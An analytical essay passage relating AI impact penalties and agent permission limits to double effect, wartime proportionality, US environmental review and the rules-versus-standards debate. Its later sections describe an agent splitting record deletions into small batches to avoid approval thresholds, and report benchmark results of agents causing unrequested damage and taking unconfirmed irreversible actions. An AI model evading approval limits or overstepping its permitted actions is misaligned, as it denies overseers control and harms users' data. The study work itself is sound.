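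Measuring effects is also a problem for the traditional doctrine. McCormick asked what a "proportionate reason" could mean in double effect if nobody can weigh the goods involved. Grisez answered that fairness can often settle the matter. If a doctor accepts harsh side effects for patients but would not accept them for their own family, the reason is not proportionate. This test exposes double standards without putting a value on anything, but a reckless doctor who would treat family members just as harshly would pass it.

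### Goods that cannot be put on one scale

Grisez and the legal philosopher John Finnis argued that basic goods such as life, knowledge and friendship have no common measure. Finnis thought adding them up was as senseless as adding the size of a page, the number six and the mass of a book.

McCormick replied that people do manage to compare goods: "Somehow or other, in fear and trembling, we commensurate." People who go to war for their freedom, for example, show that they are willing to sacrifice life for it. Grisez accepted that people rank goods by choosing between them, but objected that such a ranking comes too late to guide the choice. The theologian Edward Vacek argued that people must be able to compare values, because otherwise they could not say that a human being is worth more than a stone. His example shows only that some comparisons are possible.

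In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option does not make it the better choice. Suppose a tenant can save either her late mother's letters or her piano from a flood, and cannot say which matters more. If they were equal in value, an extra £10 for saving the piano would settle the question, so if it doesn't, they are not equal.

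An impact penalty cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If an agent assigned the same number to the letters and the piano, the £10 would determine which it saved. A sceptic could say that one matters more to the tenant and she doesn't know which. That would explain her hesitation equally well, but the agent would still have no number to use.

The theologian Paul Ramsey thought double effect was important because people sometimes have to choose between incommensurable values. As *Paul Ramsey and the Rule of Double Effect* (1987) reconstructs his argument, they can do so either by using double effect or by looking for a commensurate reason, and since the second method fails, they must use the first. The article objects that there are other methods. Double effect also has its own proportionality condition, so it does not avoid the problem of comparing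 such values.

### Excessive civilian losses in war

International law requires commanders to make comparisons of this kind. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The article gives no ratio, so a commander has to judge how many expected deaths would be excessive for destroying a bridge, for example. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor and thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh civilian harm and military advantage differently.

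They may also disagree about which advantages to count. Suppose an attack on a bridge will probably kill 12 civilians. By itself, the attack delays a convoy for a day, but together with five other attacks it cuts off an army. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, refers to the "overall" military advantage, which makes it easier to count cutting off the army as part of the advantage.

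The Statute also makes such an attack a crime only if the harm is "clearly" excessive. Luis Moreno-Ocampo, the court's first prosecutor, explained in a 2006 letter about Iraq that civilian deaths do not in themselves prove a war crime, even if the attacker foresaw them. This standard gives judges less need to agree on the exact value of a bridge or a life, but it leaves doubtful cases unpunished.

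Other rules of war are closer to Aquinas's test. The Red Cross rules quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia require attackers to take all feasible precautions to minimize civilian harm and to give warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Each side must also, where feasible, move civilians under its control away from military targets. Philosophers who use the tactical bomber as an example never mention these duties. Without deciding how much a factory was worth, an investigator can often check whether the attacker could have bombed it at night, when it was empty.

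Precautions can endanger the soldiers who take them. Walzer thought soldiers must accept some of that danger to spare civilians, and gave the example of Free French airmen who bombed occupied France from low altitude to aim better. Suppose a high-altitude raid would probably kill ten civilians and no airmen, while a low-altitude one would probably kill four civilians and one airman. Neither raid is safer for both groups, so a commander has to decide how much risk to the airmen is justified. Walzer set the limit roughly where any further risk would doom the operation or make its losses too heavy for it to be repeated. This avoids putting a value on an airman's life, but someone still has to judge which losses are too heavy.

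### Sedation at the end of life

In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld New York's ban on assisted suicide. Chief Justice William Rehnquist used double effect to explain why a state could still allow doctors to give pain relief that might hasten death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he applied the same reasoning to terminal sedation, in which doctors make a dying patient unconscious because painkillers no longer work. The patient receives no artificial food or water, so death becomes inevitable if it was not already close.

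Doctors can often avoid weighing comfort against life by giving no more of a drug than the patient needs. Specialists agree that opioids rarely suppress breathing when doctors use them appropriately, so pain relief seldom shortens life. Terminal sedation is a harder choice because the patient may lose days of life.

How much those days matter depends on the patient. If she wants to die sooner, a hastened death may not harm her, in which case the doctor does not need double effect to excuse it. If she is looking forward to a visit from her family, the doctor's compassion does not override her wish to live until then. Much of what the proportionality condition was supposed to settle therefore depends on the patient's consent.

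Rebecca Dresser, Dan Brock and Timothy Quill, the doctor named in the case, argued that double effect, applied consistently, would forbid terminal sedation. They wrote that doctors withdraw life-prolonging treatment intending to hasten death, which is often what the patient wants. If they are right, even the best reason for hastening death would not satisfy the doctrine, because the doctor intends the death.

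### How programs decide what is proportionate

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote the proportionality condition as a calculation. Their program adds up the values of an action's effects and checks that the total exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, which they set at 0.5 for the trolley cases. Each death has a value of −1. On a simple count, switching the trolley prevents two deaths and causes one, for a net gain of 1, so the action passes. It would have failed if they had set $\gamma$ at 1, because the total must be greater than the threshold.

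A fixed threshold also treats very different trades alike. Killing 500 people to save 501 has the same net gain of 1, so it would pass this condition too. A designer could instead require a minimum ratio of lives saved to lives lost, but that would be a different judgment about what counts as proportionate. None of the program's conditions requires it to look for a less harmful action, although this part of proportionality depends least on ranking goods.

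An impact penalty makes an agent look for less harmful actions. If two methods earn the same reward, the agent chooses the one with the smaller deviation, whatever the value of $\beta$. But the deviation measure combines the flats and the trees into one number before $\beta$ determines how much reward justifies a given amount of damage.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300) for each penalty on each board, and picked the one with the best average score over the last 100 training episodes. This score was separate from the agent's reward and hidden from the agent. It measured whether the agent did its task and did it safely, and they described it as representing "the designer's true preferences". Information about what people value therefore affected the agent's behaviour through the choice of $\beta$, even when the deviation measure contained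 none.

This comparison was fair because it tested each penalty at its best, which also makes the failures more convincing. The unreachability penalty scored 0 on the board with the box, so none of the eight values made it work there. The successes are weaker evidence for a value-free penalty, because choosing $\beta$ required knowing the desired behaviour in advance.

The earlier example of the vase and the omelette shows how much can depend on that score. The robot spares the vase if $\beta$ is above 4 and makes the omelette if $\beta$ is below 100. If a designer tries the same eight values and gives the best score to a robot that does both, the search will select 10 or 30. If the eggs instead belong to a rare bird and the designer wants them to hatch, the best score will go to a robot that leaves them alone, and the search will select 300. The formula, the rewards and the deviations are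 the same in both cases.

A defender of impact penalties could reply that the designer has supplied very little information. Choosing one of eight values takes at most three yes-or-no answers, far fewer than it would take to list everything people care about. But the chosen value reflects only the situations on the test boards. If the designer had tested the robot with the vase but no eggs, the values 10, 30, 100 and 300 would all have scored equally well, although at 300 the robot would never make an omelette.

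## Screening by category and significance in environmental review

US federal agencies make thousands of decisions a year that could affect the environment, and they can't weigh the benefits and harms of each one in detail. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, they first sort most decisions by category. They then decide how much to study a project based on whether its effects are likely to be "significant", a word the Act does not define.

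### Three levels of review

Suppose a company wants to build a power line across federal land. The agency that manages the land first checks whether the project fits one of its categorical exclusions. The Bureau of Land Management, for example, has exclusions for snow fences and nesting platforms for wild birds. If the project fits an exclusion and nothing about it is unusual, the agency can approve it without further study. If no exclusion fits, the agency writes an environmental assessment, or goes straight to a full impact statement if it already expects significant effects.

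| Level | When an agency uses it | Limits since 2023 | Estimated share of reviews, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | This kind of action normally has no significant effect | None (usually takes days or weeks) | About 95% |
| Environmental assessment | No significant effect is foreseeable, or its significance is unknown | 1 year, 75 pages | Under 5% |
| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | 2 years, 150 pages (300 for very complex projects) | Under 1% |

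The shares come from *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. They are estimates, because many agencies do not routinely count their exclusions and assessments. Among the agencies with data, the Forest Service had the lowest share of exclusions, at 78% of 14,574 reviews over five years. Its true share was probably higher, because it did not record some routine exclusions.

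Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, analysed a newer public dataset for the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental non-profit. Of 31,508 energy-related reviews, mostly since 2000, 91% were exclusions. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management. These two agencies supplied about 98% of the reviews, so the overall share is weak evidence about the rest of the government. The figures also count each decision equally, whether it concerns a snow fence or a pipeline. Agencies were more likely to study larger solar projects in detail than smaller ones.

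### Extraordinary circumstances

An action that fits an exclusion may still need study if there are extraordinary circumstances, such as an endangered species living at the site of a proposed snow fence. The Department of the Interior, which includes the Bureau of Land Management, lists nine such circumstances, among them risks to public health, effects on wetlands and historic sites, highly uncertain effects, and actions that would set a precedent.

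A computer could check whether a project meets the limits of many exclusions. For example, one of Interior's exclusions covers deliberate burning of up to 4,500 acres to reduce the risk of wildfire, and that area can be measured on a map. But all nine extraordinary circumstances include the word "significant" or "significantly", so an official applying the exclusion still has to judge significance, which the category was supposed to make unnecessary.

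The definition of an exclusion also depends on how often significant effects occur, not on how bad they could be. The Council on Environmental Quality (2026) interprets "normally" in the definition as "considerably more often than not" in *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*. In 2009, federal officials used an exclusion to approve BP's plan for the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Exploratory wells seldom cause large spills, so the plan fitted a category of normally harmless actions. A year later the well blew out, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history.

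Under the same guidance, an agency may apply an exclusion despite an extraordinary circumstance if it decides that significant harm is unlikely or changes the project to avoid it. An agency's own procedures may be stricter. Interior's, for example, require further study whenever one of the nine circumstances applies. However, an Interior official may rely on another agency's decision to exclude substantially the same action without checking again for extraordinary circumstances.

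### How officials judged significance

From 1978, government-wide regulations required agencies to judge significance by context and intensity. Context meant the setting, so felling an acre of trees could matter more in a town park than in a large forest. Intensity meant the severity of the effect, and the regulations listed ten factors for judging it, including public health, endangered species, scientific uncertainty, controversy about the effects, and whether the action might break an environmental law. The regulations didn't assign weights to the factors or set a cut-off, so two careful officials could consider all ten and disagree about whether an effect was significant.

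The 1978 test also treated an effect as potentially significant even if the agency thought it was beneficial on balance. It resembled an absolute impact penalty, which counts gains as well as losses. Counting both is more reasonable when an official is deciding whether to study a project than when an agent is deciding whether to act. A large change may deserve study even if it turns out to be an improvement, and the study does not prevent the change.

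Congress wrote the three levels of review into the Act in 2023 but left "significant" undefined. It also set deadlines and page limits and allowed agencies to adopt one another's exclusions.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order on which the government-wide regulations rested. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal of the regulations final, on the ground that the Council had no power to bind other agencies without that order. Each agency now writes its own procedures, in consultation with the Council.

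The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) moved most of its procedures into a handbook, which the department can change more quickly than a regulation. The handbook's criteria for significance include economic effects and effects on Americans' quality of life. Officials may also set benefits against harm to the same resource. If a project would kill 1,000 fish in a river but add 1,000 others by restoring a spawning ground, the handbook may let the agency dismiss the effects as insignificant just because they balance. The 1978 test did not allow this. The change is like replacing an absolute penalty in an AI impact measure with one that lets gains offset losses.

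Interior also removed three extraordinary circumstances. The first covered highly controversial effects and unresolved conflicts over resources, and the department argued that people had misread it as covering any controversial project. The second covered possible breaches of environmental law, which the department considered a matter for the final decision, not evidence of a significant effect. The third covered effects on poor and minority communities, and the department removed it because the President had revoked the order it was based on.

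The Interior Department used a categorical exclusion to decide that its new rule needed no environmental study, because the rule was procedural and approved no particular project.

### Categories and political priorities

The treatment of cumulative effects, the combined effects of many separate actions, shows how closely the categories have followed changes of government.

| Year | President | Government-wide rule on cumulative effects |
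|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Carter | Agencies must consider them |
| 2020 | Trump | Requirement removed |
| 2022 | Biden | Requirement restored |
| 2025 | Trump | Removed with the rest of the regulations |

Changes to the regulations did not alter how a river responds to the combined pollution from ten factories. The Interior Department argues that its own changes do not alter the legal duty, because NEPA itself has never mentioned cumulative effects. Critics think the changes reduce that duty. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* lists similar revisions at other departments, several of which replaced their regulations with non-binding guidance.

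Data centres are a recent example. A July 2025 executive order directed agencies to identify exclusions that could speed up the construction of large data centres for AI, and required the Council to work with agencies on new ones. A project could qualify if it would add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or if its sponsor had committed at least $500 million. The order limited new exclusions to actions that normally have no significant effect, so it did not exempt every large data centre. But it made large size a reason for faster treatment, although size is usually a reason for more study.

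In February 2026 the Department of Energy began to exclude some advanced nuclear reactors, whose likely customers include data centres, from detailed environmental study. The American Public Power Association (2026) reported the department's argument that the new designs have inherent safety features and would contain radioactive material in an accident. The exclusion took effect a month before the deadline for public comments. According to National Law Review, the department will still check each site for extraordinary circumstances and cumulative effects before it applies the exclusion.

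A new category can be justified if the technology has become safer, which is the department's argument about reactors. That argument does not apply to a gas turbine whose emissions are the same in either category. Environmental Protection Network's *The Hidden Health Costs of AI Data Centers* (2026), which criticizes the administration's changes, cites an estimate that air pollution linked to US data centres could impose annual health costs of $11.7 billion to $20.9 billion by 2028. The estimate does not include any effect of the weaker rules, so it can't show how much harm the exclusions will do, but it suggests that the health effects of this pollution are large whatever category a project is in.

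Excluding a project from environmental study does not exempt it from other environmental laws. Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* explains that agencies use the Act to coordinate those laws, which would still apply without it. But governments can change those laws too. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump exempts data centres and rockets from environmental law* that, on one day in July 2026, the administration moved to exempt rocket launches from environmental study and power plants serving data centres from limits meant to prevent acid rain.

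### The case for more exclusions

Supporters of these changes point to the time and money that studies take. The Department of Energy paid its contractors a median of $1.4 million per impact statement between 2003 and 2012, according to GAO. Bloomberg Law's *White House Gives Agencies Playbook on Permitting Shortcuts* (2026) reports that an exclusion can shorten a review from several years to a few weeks in the most extreme cases. If 1,000 similar projects have all proved harmless, studying the next one in detail probably wastes money. Delaying a solar farm or a power line that would replace coal can also harm the environment.

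Before the latest changes, the median time to complete an impact statement had already fallen from 3.5 years in 2013–2016 to 2.4 years in 2021–2024. The Interior Department replied that agencies completed only 232 statements in the later period, compared with 621 in the earlier one, and had received extra money for reviews. It added that 2.4 years still exceeds the two-year limit.

The reformers also argue that the changes make review more predictable. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) says they give investors the certainty they need. A developer who knows in advance that a project fits an exclusion can plan accordingly. But rules that change with each president offer little certainty for a project that takes ten years. New exclusions may also be vulnerable in court because the Council no longer expects agencies to seek public comment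 before creating them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* warns that omitting this step could expose both agencies and developers to lawsuits.

An agency can save time without excluding more projects by studying a whole region or programme once and then writing shorter reviews for individual sites. Zapatka and Landau found that these shorter statements took less time than ordinary ones, though they did not count the time spent on the broader study. Only about 12% of the assessments and statements for low-carbon energy used either part of this approach.

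### A duty to study

An agency that completes a full impact statement may still approve a harmful project. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court considered a proposed ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Court held that the Forest Service had to study the danger but did not have to adopt a plan to prevent it. After studying the effects properly, the service could approve the resort even if the whole herd would be lost.

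The Act therefore standardizes what officials must find out and publish, but lets them decide whether the deer matter more than the skiing. This makes it easier for people with different values to accept the same procedure. The study may still affect the decision, because opponents can use it and officials may notice a better design. GAO found that evidence for these benefits was mostly qualitative, although some officials said they had found design problems through the studies that would have been more expensive to correct later.

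Unlike the Act, an impact penalty changes what the agent chooses without explaining the choice to anyone, and the designer has to decide beforehand how much each effect counts. An agent that wrote a forecast and waited for approval would be closer to the Act. Its designer could leave the final weighing of effects to a person, but would still have to decide which actions needed a forecast and which effects it should cover.

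### Size thresholds in Europe

The European Union's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive relies more openly on lists. Projects on the first list always need an assessment, and many entries specify a size:

- power stations with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts
- airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres
- new roads of four or more lanes that run for at least 10 kilometres
- pig farms with more than 3,000 places for pigs over 30 kilograms

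A second list includes many smaller versions of these projects. Each member state screens projects on this list case by case, by thresholds it sets itself, or both. It must consider each project's character, location and likely effects, including effects in combination with other projects. As in the United States, an authority may approve a project even after an assessment predicts serious damage.

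Size thresholds are easy to apply, and a developer can usually tell in advance which side a project falls on. But a farm with 3,001 pigs does almost the same damage as one with 3,000, and a small project in a fragile place can do more damage than a large one elsewhere.

The European Court of Justice dealt with this problem in a 1999 case against Ireland, which required an assessment of peat extraction only if it covered at least 50 hectares. No peat project had gone through an assessment, although machines had made small-scale extraction much more intensive and valuable bogs were disappearing. The Court held that Ireland could not set thresholds by size alone, ignoring a project's nature and location, and that it had to prevent developers from avoiding assessment by splitting their projects. A European authority therefore has to make some of the same judgments about location and cumulative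 effects as a US official who looks for extraordinary circumstances.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

Any limit that applies to one action at a time can be avoided by splitting a large action into smaller ones. An 18,000-acre burn is too large for Interior's exclusion, but four burns of 4,500 acres would each qualify. Or suppose an agency treats any loss of up to 5% of a stream's flow as insignificant, and 20 farms in turn each take 5% of what remains. The stream then has $0.95^{20}$ of its original flow, or about 36%. Each farm's effect looks small because the agency compares it with the stream as the previous farm left it. A stepwise inaction baseline also takes earlier losses as given.

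To address this, the 1978 regulations required agencies to add a project's effects to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. The regulations also barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by dividing an action into small parts. Under these rules, an agency reviewing the twentieth farm's application would have had to consider the other 19.

The new rules give less protection. Interior's old list of extraordinary circumstances covered actions directly related to others whose effects were "individually insignificant but cumulatively significant". The new version mentions only actions directly related to others that may have significant effects. The old wording described a series of individually insignificant actions much more clearly, though Interior called the word "cumulative" unnecessary. Its officials may also choose whether to study the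 effects of separate projects.

Agencies may now combine several exclusions to cover one large action, a practice the Council used to discourage because of the danger of splitting projects. Interior defends the change by saying that officials no longer have to break a large project into artificial pieces and must still check the whole project for extraordinary circumstances. That check is a safeguard within one project, but it would not protect the stream if each farm applied separately.

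### Permission lists for AI agents

Developers can control AI agents with similar categories. A coding agent might read files freely, run a test before changing them, and wait for a person's approval before deleting a database. These categories are useful because the agent only has to recognize the type of action, not measure its impact on the whole world. But they share the weaknesses of exclusions in environmental review. A normally harmless action may be disastrous in an unusual setting, and if the need for approval depends on an action's size, the agent can avoid asking by keeping each action below the limit.

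Suppose a company lets an agent delete up to 100 customer records without approval. To free storage space, the agent plans to delete 10,000.

| When the agent must ask a person | One deletion of 10,000 | 100 deletions of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One action would delete more than 100 | Asks | Never asks |
| The day's total would pass 100 | Asks | Never asks if it deletes 100 a day |
| The task's total would pass 100 | Asks | Asks before the second deletion |

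If approval takes time and the agent earns more reward for finishing quickly, training can favour small batches even if the agent has no wish to deceive. An ordinary impact penalty can avoid this weakness. At 0.01 points per record, the agent loses 100 points whether it deletes the records together or in batches. An exemption for small actions reduces the penalty for the batches to zero.

A running total solves this problem for one agent working on one task. But if the company runs 100 agents and each deletes 100 records for a different task, together they delete the same 10,000 records without anyone's approval. The 1978 approach would count all the agents' deletions together. But if that total never reset, an agent that removed one duplicate record a day would eventually have to ask for approval every day, and people who receive constant requests may start approving them without reading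 them.

The designer also has to decide which actions belong in the same total. Besides deleting records, an agent could move them to an archive nobody can open, or cancel the passwords customers use to see them. A total that counts only deletions would miss both. To include them, the designer has to recognize that the limit is meant to protect customers' access to their data, not just the number of records on a disk.

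## Fixed rules and judgment by standard

Lawyers would call a limit of 100 deletions a rule, because its content is fixed before the agent acts. An instruction to delete only what a careful employee would delete is a standard, because exactly what it requires is decided only when a particular case comes up. Rane uses traffic laws to explain the difference to AI researchers. A ban on driving faster than 25 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at excessively high speeds in bad weather is a standard. The duty to take reasonable care is also a standard.

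### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as partly a question of when to work out what the law requires. A legislature that writes a rule does most of this work in advance. A standard takes less work to write, but everyone who follows it and every judge who applies it must work out what it means.

Suppose a rule costs 100,000 to write and 10 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs 10,000 to write and 100 to apply. These figures are invented. After $n$ uses, the rule is cheaper if

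$$100{,}000 + 10n < 10{,}000 + 100n$$

which is true once $n$ passes 1,000. After 200 uses, the standard has cost 30,000 and the rule 102,000. After 10,000 uses, the standard has cost 1,010,000 and the rule 200,000. Rules therefore suit situations that keep recurring. Millions of people drive every day, but hardly anyone builds a chimney inside a haystack.

An AI agent may take the same kind of action millions of times, which favours rules. But more capable models make standards more attractive. If a model could apply the standard for 11 instead of 100, the rule would not break even until it had been used 90,000 times.

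Kaplow also considers how rules and standards affect behaviour. People are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is, and a driver can read a speed limit with less effort than it takes to guess what a court will later call excessive. He treats the distinction between rules and standards as separate from how detailed a law is. A list of speed limits for every road in every kind of weather is still a rule if someone sets the limits in advance. By that definition, relative reachability is a complicated rule, since the designer fixes the formula before the agent acts.

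The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), explains why rules sometimes give bad results. A rule is a generalization that serves a purpose but does not fit it in every case. If a restaurant bans dogs because they disturb customers, the ban covers a quiet guide dog (over-inclusive) and misses a customer who shouts into his phone (under-inclusive). The owner could make an exception whenever the ban fails its purpose, but she would then be applying the purpose instead of the rule. Schauer thought it could still make sense to follow an imperfect rule, because people who judge each case for themselves also make mistakes. If a rule gives the wrong answer in 5% of cases and an agent's own judgment is wrong in 10%, the agent should follow the rule, provided the two kinds of mistake are equally serious.

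The choice between rules and standards may not be neutral either. Duncan Kennedy, an American legal scholar, argued in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) that disputes about legal form and disputes about what the law should achieve are aspects of one conflict. He associated rules with individualism, which leaves people free to pursue their own interests within fixed limits, and standards with altruism, which expects them to consider one another. Under a rule, a shopkeeper can do anything to a rival that the rule doesn't forbid, but a standard of fairness requires the shopkeeper to consider the rival's position. The association is loose, since many people prefer rules in some areas and standards in others.

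### The duty to get out and look

In *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman* (1927), the US Supreme Court tried to set a fixed rule for what reasonable care requires at railway crossings. A train had killed Nathan Goodman as he drove across a line that he could not see clearly until he was close to it, and his widow sued the railway. Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle. If he relies on not having heard a train, he does so at his own risk. Holmes thought that where the right conduct was clear, courts should specify it themselves rather than leave the question to a jury.

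The rule lasted seven years. John Pokora was driving his truck toward a railway crossing in Springfield, Illinois, where parked box cars hid the main tracks. According to *Torts*, a note on the case in the Michigan Law Review, he stopped ten or fifteen feet from the side track, looked and listened as well as he could, and drove on, and a train hit him. The trial judge decided for the railway without asking the jury, ruling that Pokora had been careless as a matter of law.

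The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1934. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out to look might have been useless, because a train could have approached by the time Pokora returned to the truck and drove forward. Cardozo still allowed courts to set fixed rules, but they had to take them from "the facts of life", and only where breaking the rule would be so plainly negligent that no reasonable person could disagree. A jury would have to decide whether Pokora had been careful enough.

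Holmes made a rule for the whole country from a case about one accident, much as an AI designer may set the strength of an impact penalty from a few test boards.

### A separate instruction for every case

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2016), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict that this difficulty will disappear. They expect lawmakers to state a general goal and machines to translate it into a precise instruction for each situation, called a micro-directive. Instead of a speed limit or a warning to drive carefully, a driver would see the right speed for her, given the road and the weather. Micro-directives would combine the certainty of a rule with the flexibility of a standard. Rane thinks machine learning researchers have many reasons to doubt this prediction and to be wary of letting algorithms decide who is guilty.

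Even with perfect prediction, someone would have to set the goal, and Casey and Niblett accept that lawmakers would do so. Suppose that driving at 40 miles per hour instead of 30 saves two minutes, worth 40 cents each, and raises the chance of a death by one in ten million. If lawmakers value a life at $10 million, the added risk costs $1, which is more than the 80 cents of time saved, so the machine sets the driver's speed at 30. If they value a life at $5 million, the risk costs 50 cents and the machine sets her speed at 40. The prediction is the same in both cases. Rizzo, in *Rules Versus Cost-Benefit Analysis in the Common Law*, calls economic legislation that is neutral about policy a contradiction in terms, and a micro-directive would likewise need a policy before it could set a speed.

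### Where limits on AI systems fall

A hard constraint, such as a ban on an agent switching off its own monitoring, is a rule. A fixed impact penalty is also a rule, but it lets the agent do damage if the reward is large enough. In other methods, what the limit forbids is either learned or left to the system's judgment when it acts.

The most common way to learn limits is from human feedback. People see two of a system's outputs and choose the one they prefer, and a second model learns to give each output a score $r$. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

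$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose that in output A a robot walks around a vase, and in output B it breaks the vase to save time. In one group of people, 90% prefer A. In another group, who care more about speed, 20% do. If a company hires four people from the first group for every one from the second, 76% of its raters will prefer A, and the gap between the scores will be 1.15. If it hires equal numbers, 55% will prefer A and the gap will be 0.20. The difference in hiring makes the learned penalty for breaking the vase almost six times as large in the first case, although nobody at the company has expressed a view about vases.

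Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), tried to learn limits without asking anyone. Their robot assumes that a person has been acting in a room for some time before it arrives. It considers different accounts $\theta$ of what that person wants, and asks how likely each would have made the state $s_0$ that it finds:

$$P(\theta \mid s_0) \propto P(\theta)\,P(s_0 \mid \theta)$$

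Suppose a vase stands on the shortest route across a room that its owner has crossed ten times. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have had a 50% chance of breaking it on each crossing, so it would still be whole with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. If she did care, it would certainly be whole. A robot that at first thought both equally likely, and then found the vase whole, would be 99.9% sure that she cares.

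The method fails if the person never had a reason to go near the vase. The vase would then be whole whether or not she cared about it, so the robot can't infer her preference from its condition. Shah's group tested this case, and their robot broke the vase, while agents with a relative reachability penalty or a simple penalty on deviation left it intact. These penalties were safer here because they ignore values and so needed no evidence that anyone cared about the vase. The learned limit would also be a poor guide to anything that people have damaged through neglect or because they had no choice. For example, a robot that found a polluted river might conclude that the people living nearby wanted it polluted.

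Developers can instead write principles in ordinary language and train a system to follow them. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Models must still stay within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, so the new version combines a few rules with broad standards.

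Kaplow's analysis gives a reason for this change. Detailed guidance saves little effort if a model can easily work out a sensible answer, and no guidance can cover every request from more than a billion users. But outsiders find it harder to predict how a model will apply a standard. A user can check whether a model followed an instruction to ask before deleting a file, whereas two careful people may disagree about whether it minimized harm. To minimize harm, the model has to decide what to compare the result with and which losses count, because the word "harm" does not specify either.

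### How current agents do in tests

A small experiment in 2026 tested whether models apply the law's standard of care when nobody mentions it. The experimenter asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 about five everyday plans, such as throwing bags of broken glass into a dumpster. Each model answered 100 times when asked for its opinion and 100 times when told to consider only negligence law. The experimenter, with help from one of the models, scored the answers from 1 (advises against the plan) to 5 (approves it).

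Mentioning negligence law lowered the average score by 0.58 points. Claude's score for the broken glass fell from 4 to 1 because it began to consider the workers who might handle the bags. But the stricter scores were not always closer to the ones the experimenter thought a lawyer might give. The models' average distance from those scores barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.57 (calculated from the published averages). For a football player's plan to throw a ball to a child in the crowd, for example, the experimenter's score was 4, but Gemini's fell from 2.8 to 1. The test used only five plans and one person's legal opinion, and it measured the models' advice rather than their actions.

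In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested agents for "harmful success", in which an agent finishes an innocent task but causes damage that nobody asked for. In one task, a user wants a script that appends one file to another without adding the same text twice if it runs again. An agent can meet the request by emptying the source file after copying it, which destroys the user's original.

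The researchers built the test from 200 coding tasks. One model reworded each task slightly, either leaving out a detail or giving the agent more freedom, and wrote a program to detect a particular kind of damage. An agent then attempted the task. If it finished without doing the damage, or failed the task, the first model tried again, up to five times. This produced 1,046 tasks on which an agent had succeeded and done harm. Two models scored them for quality, and the researchers kept the best 150. They then tried those on four stronger agents that had not been used to build the test.

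| Agent | Finished the task | Finished and did the damage | Finished without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

These figures show that the stronger agents often made the same mistakes as a weaker agent, and that a developer who checked only whether the task was finished would have missed them. The 58% rate of damage does not apply to ordinary work, because a weaker agent had already made a mistake on every task in the test.

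The detection programs apply fixed rules, so they give the same result every time and nobody has to interpret what the agent did. But the researchers needed a standard to decide which rules to use. Three people checked a sample of 25 of the 150 tasks, asking, among other things, whether the damage fell outside what a user would reasonably expect. By majority vote they accepted 84%, though they agreed only moderately. If they would have rejected the same share of all 150 tasks, and every rejected task had been counted as damage, about 42% of the tasks would still have ended in unwanted damage. The programs also give every kind of damage equal weight, so a file that too many people can edit counts as much as a deleted one.

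*Small agents should know what their tools do* tested whether small models could learn fixed rules about side effects. Each software tool has a label for what it does: calculate, read data, make a change that someone can correct later, or take an irreversible action. A program replays everything the agent did and checks it against three rules. The agent must get the user's confirmation before an irreversible action, must not repeat an action if that would create a duplicate, and must read data before changing it.

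The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on office tasks, such as cancelling meetings and answering email. Before training, it took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. Afterwards, it finished 99% of similar tasks and almost never broke the rules. The researchers then gave it shopping tools that it had never seen. After training, it finished 83% of the 547 shopping tasks, up from 74%, but its unconfirmed purchases, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24. It had apparently learned to ask before using certain tools rather than before doing anything irreversible. Including the labels in the tools' descriptions and renaming some of the office tools during training reduced these unconfirmed actions only to 19. Teaching the model instead to decline requests that its tools could not fulfil raised them to 64.

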